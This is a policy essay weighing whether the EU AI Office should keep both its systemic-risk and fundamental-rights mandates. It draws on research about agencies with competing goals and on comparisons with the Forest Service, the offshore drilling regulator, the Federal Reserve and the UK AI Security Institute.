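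His main case is the Forest Service, which manages the national forests. Congress originally told it to look after timber and water, added wildlife and recreation in 1960, and required it to protect the diversity of species in 1976. Timber is easy to count, but rare animals are hard to find and the beauty of a landscape is a matter of judgement. The Service kept increasing timber production through the 1980s. In 1991 congressional auditors found that it and another land agency spent very little on wildlife and regularly failed to do the monitoring they had promised.

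Recruitment helped to preserve the old priorities. In the 1950s more than 90% of the Service's professional staff were foresters, and those who disagreed with its goals tended to leave early. Attitudes had changed by the 1990s, partly because the Service had hired people from more varied professions. If the AI Office follows the same pattern, its first large rounds of hiring will affect its priorities for decades.

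The number of goals was only part of the cause. Biber notes that the White House and important members of Congress also wanted more timber, so the Service might have favoured it anyway.

Splitting an agency is the remedy economists and political scientists mention most often. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. In 2002 Congress divided the immigration service into three, separating services for immigrants from enforcement against them. But Biber thinks splitting will seldom work, because many goals concern the same thing. He writes that it would be "just plain silly" to have separate agencies for logging, mining and grazing on the same land. They would need another agency to coordinate them, which would also have several goals.

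Biber therefore also considers using one agency to check another. In the weaker version, which he calls "agency as lobbyist", the outside agency comments on decisions but cannot stop them. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights comes close to this role, since it has a permanent seat on the advisory forum and helps with the template for impact assessments. In the stronger version, "agency as regulator", the outside agency can block a decision, as the US wildlife agency can when a federal project threatens an endangered species. Under this version, the AI Office might have to wait for the rights agency to approve the part on discrimination before accepting a provider's risk assessment. Biber expects the stronger version to achieve more but to cause more litigation and delay.

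### Does combining tasks cause failure?

*Structured to Fail?* (2017), by the public policy scholar Carrigan, asks whether politicians were right to blame three disasters on regulators having more than one job. Before the financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve both set monetary policy and supervised banks. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the Minerals Management Service (MMS) sold offshore drilling rights, collected the revenue and oversaw the drilling. Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. After each disaster, the government reorganised the regulator.

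His statistics partly support it. In *Structured to Fail?*, the doctoral thesis that preceded the book, Carrigan (2012) compared 144 federal agencies using the government's own scores for how well programmes achieved their goals. On a 0-to-100 scale, the 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 48, and the other 106 averaged 57. The gap stayed at about nine points after he adjusted for agencies' budgets and political leanings.

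Two findings do not fit the usual explanation that such agencies sacrifice regulation for their other work. The 38 agencies scored almost the same on their regulatory programmes (49) as on the rest (48), so both seem to suffer. Staff in these agencies were also less likely to say they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, but accounting for this reduced the gap by only about a seventh. Such a comparison cannot rule out that Congress tends to give several jobs to agencies whose problems are hard to begin with.

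Carrigan then examined the history of MMS and came to a different view from the politicians who abolished it. His argument has four parts.

The first is that goals can conflict even when the *tasks* that serve them depend on each other. Before MMS was created in 1982, one agency leased the offshore tracts and another supervised the drilling. They duplicated some work, overlooked other work and fought over jurisdiction. At MMS, the geologists who estimated how much oil lay under a tract could also help the people who regulated the drilling there.

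Second, an agency can keep conflicting goals apart internally. The core of MMS's revenue staff worked in Colorado, more than a thousand miles from the Gulf of Mexico. They had different skills from the safety staff, and the two groups' computer systems were poorly connected. If the pursuit of revenue had undermined safety, revenue collection should have gone well, but it drew most of Congress's criticism. The separation also meant that corrected production figures did not always reach the auditors.

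Third, an agency's priorities may come from politicians. Congress held more than 20 hearings with regulation as a main subject in MMS's first 13 years, but only one in the next 15. In those 15 years, Congress passed laws to encourage drilling, and presidents of both parties supported opening more of the sea to drilling. A separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure.

Finally, an agency with several missions may cope better with uncertainty as circumstances change. For example, when drilling moved into deep water, the technology was still developing, and safety rules had to develop with it.

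Oil spills were at historically low levels until MMS's last year as regulator, but Carrigan warns that such a record can conceal a rare and extreme danger, and he does not claim that MMS regulated well. He concludes that combining conflicting goals can still be better than dividing them, depending on how much the tasks overlap.

A later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018), is closer to the AI Office's situation. It found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. The Office's two mandates both restrain the companies that make and use AI, so they do not conflict in this way, but promoting AI does conflict with them. If a European developer trained a model with computing power from an EU-funded "AI Factory", the same directorate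 would be helping the developer succeed and deciding whether to seek a fine against it.

### The case for one regulator

Shared access is the strongest practical argument for a single regulator. To test a model for hacking skills, the Office needs technical access, documents and people who know how to get around the model's restrictions. It needs the same things to test whether the model gives worse legal advice to people with foreign-sounding names. Two regulators would have to negotiate for access separately or pass information to each other, which worries companies and lawyers because of trade secrets. Critics can rightly answer that access is useful only to people who intend to look for discrimination, but a single regulator can assign people to do that.

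Some harms, such as sexual deepfakes and manipulation by companion chatbots, also belong to both mandates. Strictly dividing the mandates between two agencies would create disputes over which one is responsible for these harms. But a joint team from both agencies could handle such cases, so the overlap doesn't prove that one agency must do everything.

A single regulator would ask companies fewer duplicate questions and be less likely to give them contradictory orders. With two regulators, one might tell a company to monitor conversations closely to catch attackers, while the other told it to store fewer of them to protect privacy. A regulator with both mandates has to weigh these demands before it gives an order, but it can do so in private, whereas two agencies that disagree are more likely to put their reasons in writing. Publishing its reasoning when the two mandates conflict would reduce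 this problem.

The remaining argument for a single regulator is that it avoids gaps between bodies, like the one in offshore drilling before 1982. This is only partly true in the EU, because the Office already shares responsibility with national authorities when a biased hiring tool runs on a general-purpose model. Moving rights work on models out of the Office would add another boundary between regulators.

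### The case against

The most serious objection is that the Office will neglect whichever task is harder to judge. The theory and the Forest Service example both make this plausible, and political attention to hacking incidents in 2026 increases the risk. Carrigan's scores are somewhat reassuring, because agencies with mixed roles did not do systematically worse on one side. But he compared regulation with other work, so his scores are weak evidence about an agency with two regulatory goals. It would be safer to reserve posts and a budget for rights, as in the example with 100 days, and to publish how many of those posts and how much of that budget the Office uses.

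Another objection to a single regulator is that the two tasks require different kinds of proof. A tester can show that a model is able to attack a network by getting it to succeed once under realistic conditions. Proving discrimination usually takes a statistical comparison and then a legal argument, because under EU equality law a rule that disadvantages a group may be lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Someone trained to find dangerous capabilities may stop at the statistics or dismiss a small difference that matters greatly to those affected. However, competition authorities have long had economists and lawyers work together on the same case, so the need for different methods of proof is a better reason to hire different experts than to create another regulator.

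The last objection is that the Office is part of DG CONNECT, a department that also promotes AI. Japan's nuclear regulator was likewise part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, until the government moved nuclear oversight out of the ministry after Fukushima. The Commission can reply that the same officials gain technical knowledge from both regulating and promoting AI, and that a regulator with no interest in innovation might impose needless costs. This is partly right, but officials can understand how a model works without funding AI Factories.

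Separating systemic risk from fundamental rights would not solve that problem either, because two units in the same department would have the same superiors and face the same pressure to support European companies. Moving both mandates into an independent agency would address it, but would need new legislation and could disrupt investigations that have barely begun.

### Do product-safety methods suit fundamental rights?

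Some lawyers see a deeper problem in the AI Act, which treats AI systems much as EU law treats machines or toys. Under that approach, a manufacturer identifies the dangers, reduces them, documents the result and puts the product on sale. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, call the Act a hybrid of product safety law and the protection of fundamental rights. They argue that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two traditions.

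Almada and Petit draw on three familiar problems of regulating technology. The first is pacing, since technology usually changes faster than law. The second is what they call the regulatory lens, which they described in an earlier version of the article, *The EU AI act* (2023), as a mismatch between means and ends. The third is institutional path dependence, the tendency of institutions to continue as they began. For instance, an authority that has spent decades checking electrical goods may go on looking for defects in a product when the problem is how an employer uses it. In another version of the article, *The EU AI Act*, they warn that the Act may deliver too little of both product safety and rights protection.

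The clearest example of a poor fit is "residual risk", the risk that remains after a provider takes precautions. The Act allows a high-risk system on the market if the provider judges this risk acceptable. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls this "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". A machine's provider can estimate injuries per million hours of use and compare that rate with an accepted level. It is much harder to say how many job applicants a program may reject because of their ethnicity. StandICT.eu, a project supporting European work on technical standards, notes that many methods exist for setting acceptable levels of risk to health and safety. Methods for rights are much less developed.

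Defenders of the Act have several answers. One, in *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, is a way to decide which risks are acceptable. It combines precaution and proportionality with the safety-engineering rule that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", and it counts effects on fundamental rights when measuring risk. Under this approach, a provider that could correct the bias in a hiring tool at reasonable cost could not excuse it by pointing to a low error rate.

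Another answer concerns the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the EU treaty, which exists to create a single market. In *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, Marušić argues that lawmakers now use it to build a regulated market that includes public aims, especially the protection of fundamental rights, so that rights are part of the market rules from the start.

Rights law also weighs interests more often than the contrast with product safety suggests. The EU Charter allows proportionate limits on most rights if they respect the essence of the right, and the AI Act bans some uses that lawmakers considered intolerable. But proportionality requires a reason that someone can challenge, and the people affected may never learn that a provider has privately judged a risk acceptable. The defenders' answers work best where outsiders can see and challenge that judgement.

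The dispute over whether the Act's methods suit fundamental rights has limited bearing on whether the Office should keep both mandates. If the methods are poorly suited to protecting rights, a separate rights regulator applying the same Act would still have to use them. Changing the methods would require new guidance or a new law.

### The UK institute and the Federal Reserve

The UK chose a narrower remit. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. Other bodies, including the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office, remained responsible for discrimination and privacy.

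This arrangement lets the institute specialise, and nobody can fault it for neglecting work outside its remit. But the people with the best access to unreleased models no longer treat bias as a priority. The separation is incomplete, because the institute's work on crime includes AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which the EU's newest ban also covers.

The comparison can show that a government can run a capable testing body without a rights mandate, but not that the EU should give the AI Office's two tasks to separate bodies, because the British institute studies models and advises government, while the AI Office enforces a law that treats harm to fundamental rights as a possible systemic risk. To judge whether the British arrangement protects people from biased models, one would need to know how often the other bodies find such bias and whether they can get it corrected.

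The Federal Reserve is a closer parallel because it held both safety and rights duties. It supervised banks to keep the financial system stable, and it also protected consumers, including by writing the federal rules against discrimination in lending. After the financial crisis, critics argued that regulators had neglected consumers in favour of their core work. The Fed had begun to strengthen its mortgage rules, but Congress was not satisfied.

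Carrigan describes how the 2010 reform separated the Fed's duties. The Fed kept bank supervision, which gained its own vice chair. The Fed's defenders had argued that close contact with banks improved its other decisions. Consumer protection moved to a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau was formally part of the Fed, which funded it, but the president appointed its director, and the Fed's board could not review its rules.

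That reform reflects what Congress believed caused the failure, and Congress may have been wrong. A bank's finances are also easier to separate from its treatment of customers than a model's capabilities are from its biases. A body with a single mission can also be an easy political target. In February 2025 the Trump administration ordered the bureau's staff to stop most of their work, while the Fed continued to supervise banks.

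The AI Office could adopt the milder part of the American solution by appointing a senior official for fundamental rights, with staff and a budget that the rest of the Office could not reassign. If discrimination still received little attention after a few years, the next step would be to create a bureau inside the Commission with its own director and the right to use the Office's access to models.
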